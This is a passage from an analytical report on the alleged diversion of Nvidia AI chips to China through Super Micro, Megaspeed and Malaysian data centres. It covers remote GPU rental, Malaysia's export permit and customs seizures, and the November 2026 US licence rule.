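If these messages are genuine and prosecutors have read them correctly, Liaw knew his company had refused to deal with Megaspeed, and he looked for another way to supply it. The account describes him asking for the Japanese order but does not show how many of those servers were delivered or where they went.

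Megaspeed, which has denied breaking any law, did not immediately respond to the indictment. The indictment refers to a Megaspeed "Owner-1". *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a source who identifies this person as Alice Huang. The indictment does not allege wrongdoing by her, according to Inquisitr.

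The new charges strengthen the claim that Megaspeed's business involved diversion as well as renting out computing power. They do not account for the Blackwell chips that Nvidia's staff had not seen in Megaspeed's data centres. According to import records, most of Megaspeed's hardware came from Aivres, while this case concerns Super Micro servers.

### What Nvidia could see of such an order

Suppose Company-1 orders 100 servers with eight GPUs each. Super Micro needs 800 GPUs to build them, which it buys from Nvidia along with the GPUs for its other customers. Nvidia sees a somewhat larger order from an established American customer. If Nvidia asks who the end user is, it depends on Super Micro for the answer, and Super Micro's records list Company-1.

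The sale would not show up in Nvidia's accounts either, because both methods of sorting revenue by country depend on the direct customer, here Super Micro. Company-1's total purchases over two years were also small, at less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 alone, even when valued at the price of the finished servers.

Jensen Huang made a similar argument to the Senate in early December. Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive less than two weeks after he resigned. Oreskovic reported that Huang testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". This fits the alleged route through Company-1, in which Super Micro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Super Micro's, and the buyer in China was Company-1's.

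The argument is less convincing for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had made the company an official cloud partner, examined its ownership and sent staff to its data centres. Nvidia therefore knew much more about Megaspeed than a chip maker normally knows about an indirect customer.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. They included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the accusation against the manager is true, someone inside Nvidia could see more than the ordinary order described above would reveal, though the accusation is not evidence that Nvidia as a company knew of the exports.

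Nvidia's reactions also suggest that it could have found out more than it did. It reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers after the Super Micro investigations, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026). In early December it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures, The Straits Times reported.

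### Help from inside the supplier

Singapore's prosecutors treat Super Micro and the other suppliers in the Aperia case as victims of a buyer's lies, but in the New York case one of Super Micro's most senior salesmen allegedly told the Southeast Asian buyer what to order and helped prepare the false documents.

This makes a supplier's checks much weaker. Compliance staff rarely know foreign customers themselves, so they rely partly on what sales staff tell them. A co-founder with a seat on the board is also difficult to overrule. Super Micro's staff stopped sales made in Megaspeed's own name, but that could not block an order in another company's name if a colleague vouched for it.

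Super Micro's compliance team was an alleged target of the deception, but the company also received about $2.5 billion from Company-1. US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro so far, but they could still do so.

The allegations could also matter in Singapore, where Aperia's lawyers might ask in their defence whether anyone at Super Micro already knew who the servers were for, since a person who knows the truth is not deceived by a false statement. But the known US allegations concern other buyers, and Singapore's prosecutors have not accused anyone at Super Micro of wrongdoing.

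### The state of the case

The table shows where each defendant stood on 8 December 2026.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro co-founder who arranged orders | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Taiwan who arranged orders | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

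Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three conspiracy charges. The most serious, conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States each carry up to five.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including obstruction of justice, under a deal with prosecutors. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea is stronger evidence of diversion to China than anything yet public in the Aperia case, since a participant has admitted to the crime in court. It does not prove the charges against Liaw, which a jury would have to judge separately. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can point out that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence.

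The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded material from Super Micro that might help the defence, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Patel wrote before the December indictment, which could delay the trial again.

Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that Liaw left the company's board within a day of the March charges and that its share price fell sharply. Super Micro said at the time that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls, according to CFO Dive. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had run into trouble with export rules before.

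Super Micro has made only brief public statements about who inside the company knew about the scheme. In August 2026 it said that its current senior leaders had not known and that it was working with investigators, according to Constantin. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader when the orders were placed. In December the company blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. If neither of the two Super Micro employees in the Taiwanese indictment is Chang, prosecutors in the two countries have accused more people connected with the company than the three it blames.

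## Chinese firms renting Nvidia computing power in Malaysia

A Chinese company can train an AI model on Nvidia's newest chips without bringing them into China. It rents chips that another company owns in Malaysia and uses them over a network. If the owner bought the chips lawfully, renting them out requires none of the false paperwork that prosecutors allege in the Aperia and Super Micro cases. The industry generally treated this as legal until 19 November 2026.

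Chinese firms' renting of Nvidia computing power in Malaysia was common enough that the US government wrote a rule against the practice. The rule would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Reuters story that The Straits Times carried as *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

### How a rental works

In a hypothetical example, a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Kuala Lumpur rents computing power to an AI developer in Hangzhou.

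1. The cloud company buys 125 servers with eight GPUs each and names itself as the end user. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, they cost about $34 million.
2. It installs them in a data centre in Johor. The building often belongs to another company, which supplies the floor space, power and cooling.
3. The developer signs a contract with the cloud company to use all 1,000 GPUs for three months. At $3 per GPU per hour, this costs about $6.5 million.
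4. The developer's engineers log in from Hangzhou, copy their training data to storage in Johor and start the training.
5. When the training ends, they copy the finished model to China. The cloud company rents the servers to its next customer.

The cloud company owns the chips throughout the rental. The developer has only a contractual right to use them, but it decides what they compute and keeps the results.

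The trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 0.7 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some of the most powerful models, but the US government never enforced it. The developer in this example could therefore take its own model home without a US licence.

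The developer could also leave the model in Johor and serve users from there. This suits a company with customers in South-East Asia. It works less well for users in China, because their requests travel further and Chinese law restricts the transfer of some personal data abroad.

Real arrangements can involve a different company at each level. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. A visitor to the building would have found a Malaysian landlord and a Malaysian-registered operator, and would have needed the operator's contracts or login records to identify the Chinese user.

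### Why operators built in Johor

Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects with a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts (MW), trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 4 November 2026. Mustaffa (2026), who reported the figures in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, described Johor as the country's top location for data centres.

The 23,500 MW is a ceiling on future demand and far exceeds what the data centres use today. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) noted that only some of the 117 projects are operating and others are still under construction. For comparison, electricity demand in all of Peninsular Malaysia peaked at about 20,000 MW in 2024.

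Investment has also grown quickly, totalling nearly US$100 billion since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data centre and cloud computing projects worth RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), 35.2% of all investment it approved in that period. These national figures cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

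Much of this growth began with a shortage of sites in Singapore. The city is the region's main hub for undersea cables and corporate headquarters, but it has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres because of the power they used. It lifted the pause in 2022 and has rationed new capacity since. In 2023 it allocated about 80 MW among four applicants, including a consortium of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the data centre company AirTrunk.

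Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore and has about 26 times as much land. An operator there could get a large site and a grid connection while still using Singapore's cables, banks and engineers. The extra distance adds very little delay to network traffic, and a small delay hardly matters for training a model.

Until November 2026, US export rules also favoured Malaysia over Vietnam, where the same servers needed a licence. Malaysia itself placed few conditions on the customers. In June 2025 its trade ministry said that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions" but that evading export controls was illegal, according to an AFP story in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

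The share of this capacity that serves Chinese companies is uncertain. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance to fix the price, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The source said the potential profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power. The source also thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen" under the new US rule.

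This is one person's estimate, and it concerns reservations rather than machines in use, but it suggests that the 23,500 MW partly reflects operators' bets on future demand. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also identified projects that depend on Chinese demand as a weakness of the Malaysian boom, in an industry whose financing and returns were already in question. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that such projects could now have trouble raising money.

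### The legal position before 19 November 2026

The legality of a rental depended on how the owner had obtained the chips and what the customer did with them. The table compares renting with other ways for a Chinese company to use a controlled chip such as the B200.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Location of the chips | US licence needed before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company imports servers | The Chinese company | China | Yes |
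| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys servers | The subsidiary | Malaysia | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A Malaysian company buys servers and sends them to China | The Chinese buyer, after the sale | China | Yes, for the re-export |
| An independent Malaysian company buys servers and rents them to a Chinese company | The Malaysian company | Malaysia | Generally no |

The last answer was based on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on computing capacity. BIS applied similar reasoning to software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company that kept a program on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely was not exporting it, as long as they could not download it or receive its code.

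BIS narrowed this freedom slightly in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the same day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that suppliers might need a licence for chips that a foreign data centre would use to train AI models for Chinese parties, if they knew that a model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS based the warning on existing controls on dangerous uses, so it did not forbid training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese customer.

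The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to this kind of use, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The large majority suggests that few members thought the existing rules already prevented such use.

A different reading of the rules depends on the word "for". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, first requires a licence for exports "to" companies with Chinese headquarters, then describes the requirement as covering chips "for" such companies. A chip that a Malaysian company buys, owns and operates does not go to its Chinese customer, but one could argue that it is for that customer if the company bought it to fill their contract.

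The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same word in its November 2026 rule, writing that advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a licence. It called the new control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those assertions are right, some rentals that the industry regarded as lawful involved chips that had needed a licence from the start.

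The broad reading is most plausible when an operator builds a cluster for one Chinese customer, which specifies and pays for it. It is much weaker when a cloud company buys servers first and then rents them to any customer. Even for a dedicated cluster, BIS's earlier opinions count against the broad reading, and the control would not have needed extending if it already covered these arrangements.

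Under the May 2026 guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, provided their activities otherwise complied with the regulations. But BIS did not define "bona fide", and it granted this permission only "until further notice".

### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

In June 2024 Malaysia's then trade minister announced that ByteDance planned to spend about RM10 billion on an AI hub in the country and RM1.5 billion on expanding its data centres in Johor. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres to access Nvidia chips.

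The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 March 2026 that ByteDance was working with a small cloud company, Aolani Cloud, to deploy about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Reuters summarised the report the same day and put the likely cost at more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use the systems for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

Each system is a GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 Blackwell GPUs so that they can work almost as one machine. The 500 cabinets would contain 36,000 GPUs. The cost is about $69,000 per GPU, twice the average for Megaspeed's imports, partly because the cabinets also contain CPUs, liquid cooling and fast connections between the chips.

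DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of the slower H800 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster would have almost 18 times as many chips. Its total processing performance would be roughly 1.3 billion, about 100 times the level at which the November 2026 rule began to require a licence for serving Chinese customers.

At about 120 kW per cabinet, the cluster would draw about 60 MW, excluding cooling. That is three-quarters of the new capacity Singapore allocated in 2023, but less than 0.3% of the maximum demand approved in Malaysia.

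The reported roles in the deal were:

- Nvidia designs the chips. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* pointed out that it could not have sold them to ByteDance in China.
- Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur that also supplied Megaspeed, builds and sells the servers.
- Aolani owns and operates them.
- ByteDance uses them.

Reporters disagree on where Aolani is based. Law (2026), in *ByteDance Gains Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered AI Chips*, places it in Singapore, while TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* calls it a Malaysian operator. Both could be true if Aolani has an office in Singapore and servers in Malaysia. The difference hardly mattered under US law at the time, though a head office or parent company in China would have mattered a great deal.

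According to Tom's Hardware, Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware when the Wall Street Journal described the plan, so the new cluster would be 25 times as large as its existing business, and it was not clear who was paying for it. A bank might lend a small company the money against a long contract with a customer as rich as ByteDance, or ByteDance might pay in advance, as Alibaba's Singapore unit reportedly did with Megaspeed.

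If ByteDance did so and had exclusive use of the machines for most of their working life, the arrangement would be close to a purchase, as in Megaspeed's case. US officials could then argue that the chips were "for" ByteDance under the older licence requirement, even though Aolani legally owned them.

Nvidia, which stood to earn much of the $2.5 billion, told Tom's Hardware that ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if it was built in compliance with US export controls. This fairly described how the industry understood the rules in March 2026, but it leaves open whether the original sale to Aolani needed a licence.

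The March reports describe a plan and do not show that Aolani had installed all 500 cabinets by November, when the rules changed. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200 GPUs in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The engineers with hard drives

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in their luggage. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, which would be about 2,400 GPUs at eight per server. The engineers planned to build AI models there and take them back to China.

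A company can send training data over the internet, but a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take about 93 days at one gigabit per second, while a flight from Beijing with the data on hard drives takes a few hours. Faster connections are expensive, and a network operator could spot a transfer that large, whereas drives in a suitcase are harder to notice. The finished model is much smaller than the training data, so it is easier to take home than the data is to bring in.

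The engineers carried no chips on this trip and the rented servers stayed in Malaysia, though many accounts treated the trip as smuggling. US export rules did not generally cover a Chinese company's own data, and it made no difference under those rules whether the data arrived by air or by cable. The drives attracted attention because they made remote access visible.

The Malaysian trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It said Malaysia did not classify servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods at the time, but offered to help other governments monitor trade covered by their own export rules. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to follow local law and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China, AFP reported.

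The case also shows that a company did not have to be as large as ByteDance to use computing power remotely. At $3 per GPU per hour, 2,400 GPUs cost about $5 million a month, which a well-funded start-up can afford for a single training run. Buying them at the average price of Megaspeed's imports would have cost about $82 million.

### Whether renting leaves the United States in control

One argument for allowing these rentals is that the United States keeps some power over a chip in Johor. US officials can ask to inspect it, and BIS can threaten its owner with penalties or cut off future supplies. None of this works well against a data centre in Shanghai, where American inspectors have little access and the local authorities have no interest in helping. A Chinese firm also loses access to a rented chip when its contract ends, but can keep using a smuggled one until it wears out.

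Renting may reduce smuggling too. A Chinese developer that can lawfully rent B200s has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup for them. It also keeps using Nvidia's software, which makes it slower to move to Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Some military users are unlikely to put secret work on machines in a foreign country that cooperates with American investigators.

These advantages depend on somebody knowing who uses the chips. An operator usually knows which company pays the bill, but may not know whether that company is acting for another. If it rents out whole servers, it may also be unable to see what they are computing. Its income depends on its customers, so it has little reason to look closely. The Malaysian authorities were still considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips on 12 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to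 monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

The argument against renting is that export controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can do, and developers need the computing power more than the chips. A model trained in Johor for three months is the same as one trained on identical chips in Shanghai. BIS took this view in November 2026, reasoning that computing power at this scale could train models that support military and intelligence work. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

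In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called remote access one of several "dangerous export control loopholes" that China had exploited for years.

Renting chips is still somewhat worse than owning them for Chinese customers. The chips' owner adds a profit to the price, customers may have to send their most valuable data abroad, and a change in US policy can interrupt their work. Large numbers of rented chips near China may also make smuggling easier, because an operator that loses its customers would have unused servers to sell.

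How much control the United States keeps over rented computing power depends on whether the customer is training models or running them. Running a model for millions of users takes computing power every day, so the United States can withdraw the benefit by stopping the rental. A customer that trains a model keeps the resulting file after the rental ends. In November 2026 BIS could tell data centres in Malaysia to get a licence for their Chinese customers or face restrictions on future exports, which it could hardly have done to data centres in China. But it could not recover any model that those customers had already trained and copied to China.

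## Malaysia's export permit and the shipment stopped in 2026

Malaysia lets companies import Nvidia servers without a licence and rent them to customers abroad, but since 14 July 2025 it has required a permit to send advanced AI chips out of the country. In 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport announced two seizures of servers that lacked this permit: 72 in June and 30 in October.

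The permit requirement came a month after the trade ministry said such servers were not controlled goods. The United States was pressing Malaysia at the time to stop the chips from going on to China.

### How the permit works

The legal basis for the permit is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls trade in arms and in goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction. Most of its controls apply to a published list of goods. Section 12 is a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on the list, and the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) used it for AI chips. MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), described this as a way to close gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to the list. Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization a year later, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026),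 still described them as "unlisted" goods.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* describes the procedure:

1. The exporter checks the product against a set of technical thresholds.
2. If the product meets them, or the exporter cannot tell, the exporter emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The form asks for the chip model, the quantity, the end user, the intended use and the final destination.
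3. The secretariat replies by email, stating whether the shipment needs a permit.

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires permit applications to include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification. This ties the Malaysian permit to US law. A company that cannot get a US licence to send H100 servers to Shanghai cannot complete its Malaysian application. Malaysia can punish it for shipping them anyway, whereas Singapore prosecutes only lies told in making such a shipment.

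The thresholds copy the American ones. They cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, some less powerful data-centre chips with a high performance density, and servers that contain either. Nvidia's H20 appears to fall just below them, with a total processing performance of about 2,370, although it too needs a US licence for export to China.

The rule covers exports, goods in transit and transhipment (moving goods from one aircraft or ship to another on the way to a third country). It also applies in free zones, where traders can store and forward goods without paying Malaysian import duty.

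An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company that does so faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved for unknowing breaches.

There are no public figures for how many notices exporters have filed or how many permits MITI has granted, so it is impossible to tell whether legitimate traders use the system regularly or hardly at all.

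### Whether every shipment needs a notice

MITI announced that "all" exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US AI chips needed a permit. But the directive it issued the same day requires notice only from a person who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The act defines a restricted activity as supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, or dealing with people who do so.

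Suppose a trader in Penang sells 20 servers to a Hangzhou company that makes a shopping chatbot. According to the announcement, the sale needs a permit. But under the directive, the trader could argue that no notice was due because nothing about the buyer suggested nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law firm Rahmat Lim reached the second conclusion on a plain reading of the text, but added that MITI might still require notice in every case. Baker McKenzie raised the same doubt about exports to Chinese technology companies in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Both firms noted that the directive covers chips of any origin, while the announcement referred only to American ones.

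In its guideline, MITI tells exporters to submit the form whenever a chip meets the thresholds, which supports the broad reading. But a guideline cannot widen an act of parliament, so a defendant could challenge that reading in court. Prosecutors may prefer to rely on a false declaration, which is an offence whatever the chips are for.

### Chips that never leave Malaysia

The permit is required only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. A company that imports 1,000 servers, installs them in Johor and rents them to ByteDance needs no Malaysian permit. The directive also does not cover a sale from one company in Malaysia to another, which US law can treat as an in-country transfer.

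*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia also does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That would be about 700 megawatts, more than ten times what ByteDance's planned Blackwell cluster would draw, though the estimate does not separate AI from ordinary cloud services.

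The main limit on this business came from Nvidia. Teoh reported that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to no more than 49% of the services they offer. Megaspeed was such a partner, and its human resources manager said most of its clients were Chinese. Those clients may not have accounted for most of its business, but the remark raises the question of how Nvidia checked the limit.

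### The 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the airport's free trade zone and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, announced the seizure on 28 October. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, put the value at about RM50 million.

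The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another. The paperwork described them as electronic components. Aspalila said the shipper lacked the trade permit required to send them on, and had routed them through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the way to the next destination.

She declined to name either country. She also gave no details about the chips' origin, so it is not certain that Nvidia made them. China is an obvious guess for the destination because ordinary buyers in most of Asia had little reason to hide such a purchase, but customs has not confirmed it.

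Press reports did not explain why officers chose this shipment. They might have had a tip, noticed something odd in the documents, or been watching for a group they already knew. Aspalila linked the shipment to a network behind an attempt that customs stopped in June. According to the Reuters story *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (AsiaOne, 2026), she attributed at least five cases to the same syndicate, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total.

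The June case was similar. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reported that the equipment had passed through the airport's Free Commercial Zone without permits. The shipper had declared it as "computer components", and it too was bound for another Asian destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

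| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million | RM49.5 million |
| Value per server | RM735,000 | RM1.65 million |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, about $407,000. This suggests that they had newer chips or more chips per machine, although customs has not explained how it valued either shipment. The two seizures total RM102.4 million. If the total for the five cases was only slightly above RM100 million, the other three must have been small.

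Customs called in a Malaysian firm that had facilitated the October shipment to help with the investigation. The reports of 28 October mentioned no arrests or charges. Prosecutors could bring a case under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act. Under the directive, anyone who falsely declares the chips may also face action under other laws. The maximum fine for a company under section 12 is about 40% of the October shipment's value, so losing the servers could cost the owner more than the fine.

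### What a declaration tells a customs officer

A customs declaration describes the goods and lists their value, quantity and weight, and the names of the sender and the receiver. The trader or its agent supplies all of this information. Officers at a busy airport can open only a small share of the boxes, so they use the declarations to decide which ones to check.

Shipping documents can reveal some false declarations. An eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so 30 of them weigh several tonnes, and a declaration of cheap components at that weight would be worth checking. MITI's guideline lists comparable warning signs for exporters: large deals with new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination, and more chips than a data centre could plausibly need.

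An officer who opens the box can read the model number and compare the chip with the thresholds, but cannot see who will end up using the server. If the receiver is a real company with a real address, only an investigation can show whether it is buying for itself or for someone in China.

A truthful import declaration is even less useful. When Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix brought in servers from California, its documents could correctly state the goods, the seller and the importer without mentioning Alibaba. Imports need no licence, so nobody had to ask whether another company was involved. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia did not know who was importing the chips and had asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

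Applicants for the export permit give the end user and the final destination on a form that goes to MITI. But a smuggler who describes servers as components will not submit the form, so customs can catch the smuggler only by doubting the description.

### How much one seizure proves

The October seizure shows that Malaysian officers can find and will stop undeclared AI servers in a free zone. They would have had much less reason to look before July 2025, because a correctly declared server could usually leave without a permit.

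The seizures are little help in estimating how many shipments officers miss. If officers find half of the smuggled servers that pass through the airport, then about as much got through as the RM102 million they seized in June and October. If they find one in twenty, almost RM2 billion got through. Both rates are consistent with the public record. Knowing the reason for the inspection would help to narrow this down, because finding smuggled servers in a random check suggests there are many more, while finding them through a tip about one shipment is almost no evidence about the others.

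If customs is right that one network was behind both shipments, the June loss did not deter it. Four months later it used the same airport and almost the same false description. It may have already paid for the servers and had no better route, or enough earlier shipments may have succeeded to cover the losses.

The two seizures were also small compared with cases in court elsewhere. They were worth about $25 million, or 5% of the value of the hardware that US prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 in the Super Micro case.

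### The police investigation and the review of past shipments

Malaysian police have been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia and other AI chips through the country since April 2025, three months before the permit was introduced. Home minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail disclosed the start date on 14 November 2026. The police are examining whether traders used Malaysia as a transit point and whether local companies acted as fronts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

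MITI leads the investigation under the Strategic Trade Act, with the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs also taking part. Saifuddin called it very complex and announced no findings after 19 months.

MITI's statements that week were hard to follow. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he said he could not see which law would apply to a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres, AsiaOne reported. On 13 November the ministry denied that it had cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again.

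These positions are compatible if the police inquiry concerns the trade in general and did not yet cover Speedmatrix. Prime minister Anwar Ibrahim also said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed. Singapore had asked Malaysia in early 2025 where some servers went, but that request arose from the case against Aperia and Li Ming.

Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported, and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and other enforcement agencies would help.

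The review could find shipments that broke US law but not Malaysia's permit rules, unless the exporter also lied to customs. Aperia's alleged sales ended in February 2025, the shipments that US prosecutors valued at $510 million went to China by mid-May, and Megaspeed had completed most of its purchases by then. If any of those servers left Malaysia before 14 July 2025, the exporter did not yet have to follow the new directive. Section 12 already existed, but it required notice only where there was a link to weapons of mass destruction.

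### The proposed data-centre law

Johari said on 12 November that the government wanted companies planning data centres to disclose who would operate them, where they would be, and how many GPUs they would bring in. Officials could later check the declared number of GPUs.

Electricity use is one way to check whether declared chips are still in a data centre. *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware, citing Malay Mail) reported that operators would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power consumption. An operator that declares many GPUs but uses little electricity might have moved some of them elsewhere. Operators would also pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use.

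If an operator declares 1,000 servers that each draw 10 kilowatts at full load, their combined maximum is 10 megawatts. If it secretly exports 200, the remaining 800 draw 8 megawatts at full load. But 1,000 servers running below full load can also average 8 megawatts, so the meter reading alone doesn't show whether any are missing. Tom's Hardware cited this variation in power use and the lack of physical audits as weaknesses of the plan.

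The method would work better for very large gaps. The 60,000 or more Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia's staff did not see at Megaspeed's data centres would draw roughly 100 megawatts in use, so their absence from the electricity figures would be obvious. An operator could still say they were in a warehouse, and an inspector would then have to count them there.

Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reported in October that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill would not go to the cabinet until 2027. The economy ministry said the bill aims to manage energy and water use and ensure that the industry benefits Malaysia, but did not mention chip smuggling. The government may add Johari's disclosure rules to this bill or put them in a separate one. Neither approach would have caught the October shipment, which was only passing through the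 airport and would never have affected a Malaysian data centre's electricity use.

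## The US licence rule of November 2026

A US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the same day Malaysia's deputy trade minister promised a review of past shipments. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The country requirement mainly targets smuggling, while the data-centre requirement restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, which the industry had until then treated as legal.

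The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, following an executive order, but it covers the same classes of chips and servers as the earlier controls. Other parts of the rule deal with chip factories and formally remove the AI Diffusion Rule.

### From the 2025 draft to the final text

In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, because it feared that companies there were passing them on to China. The department never adopted the draft. Malaysia introduced its own export permit later that month.

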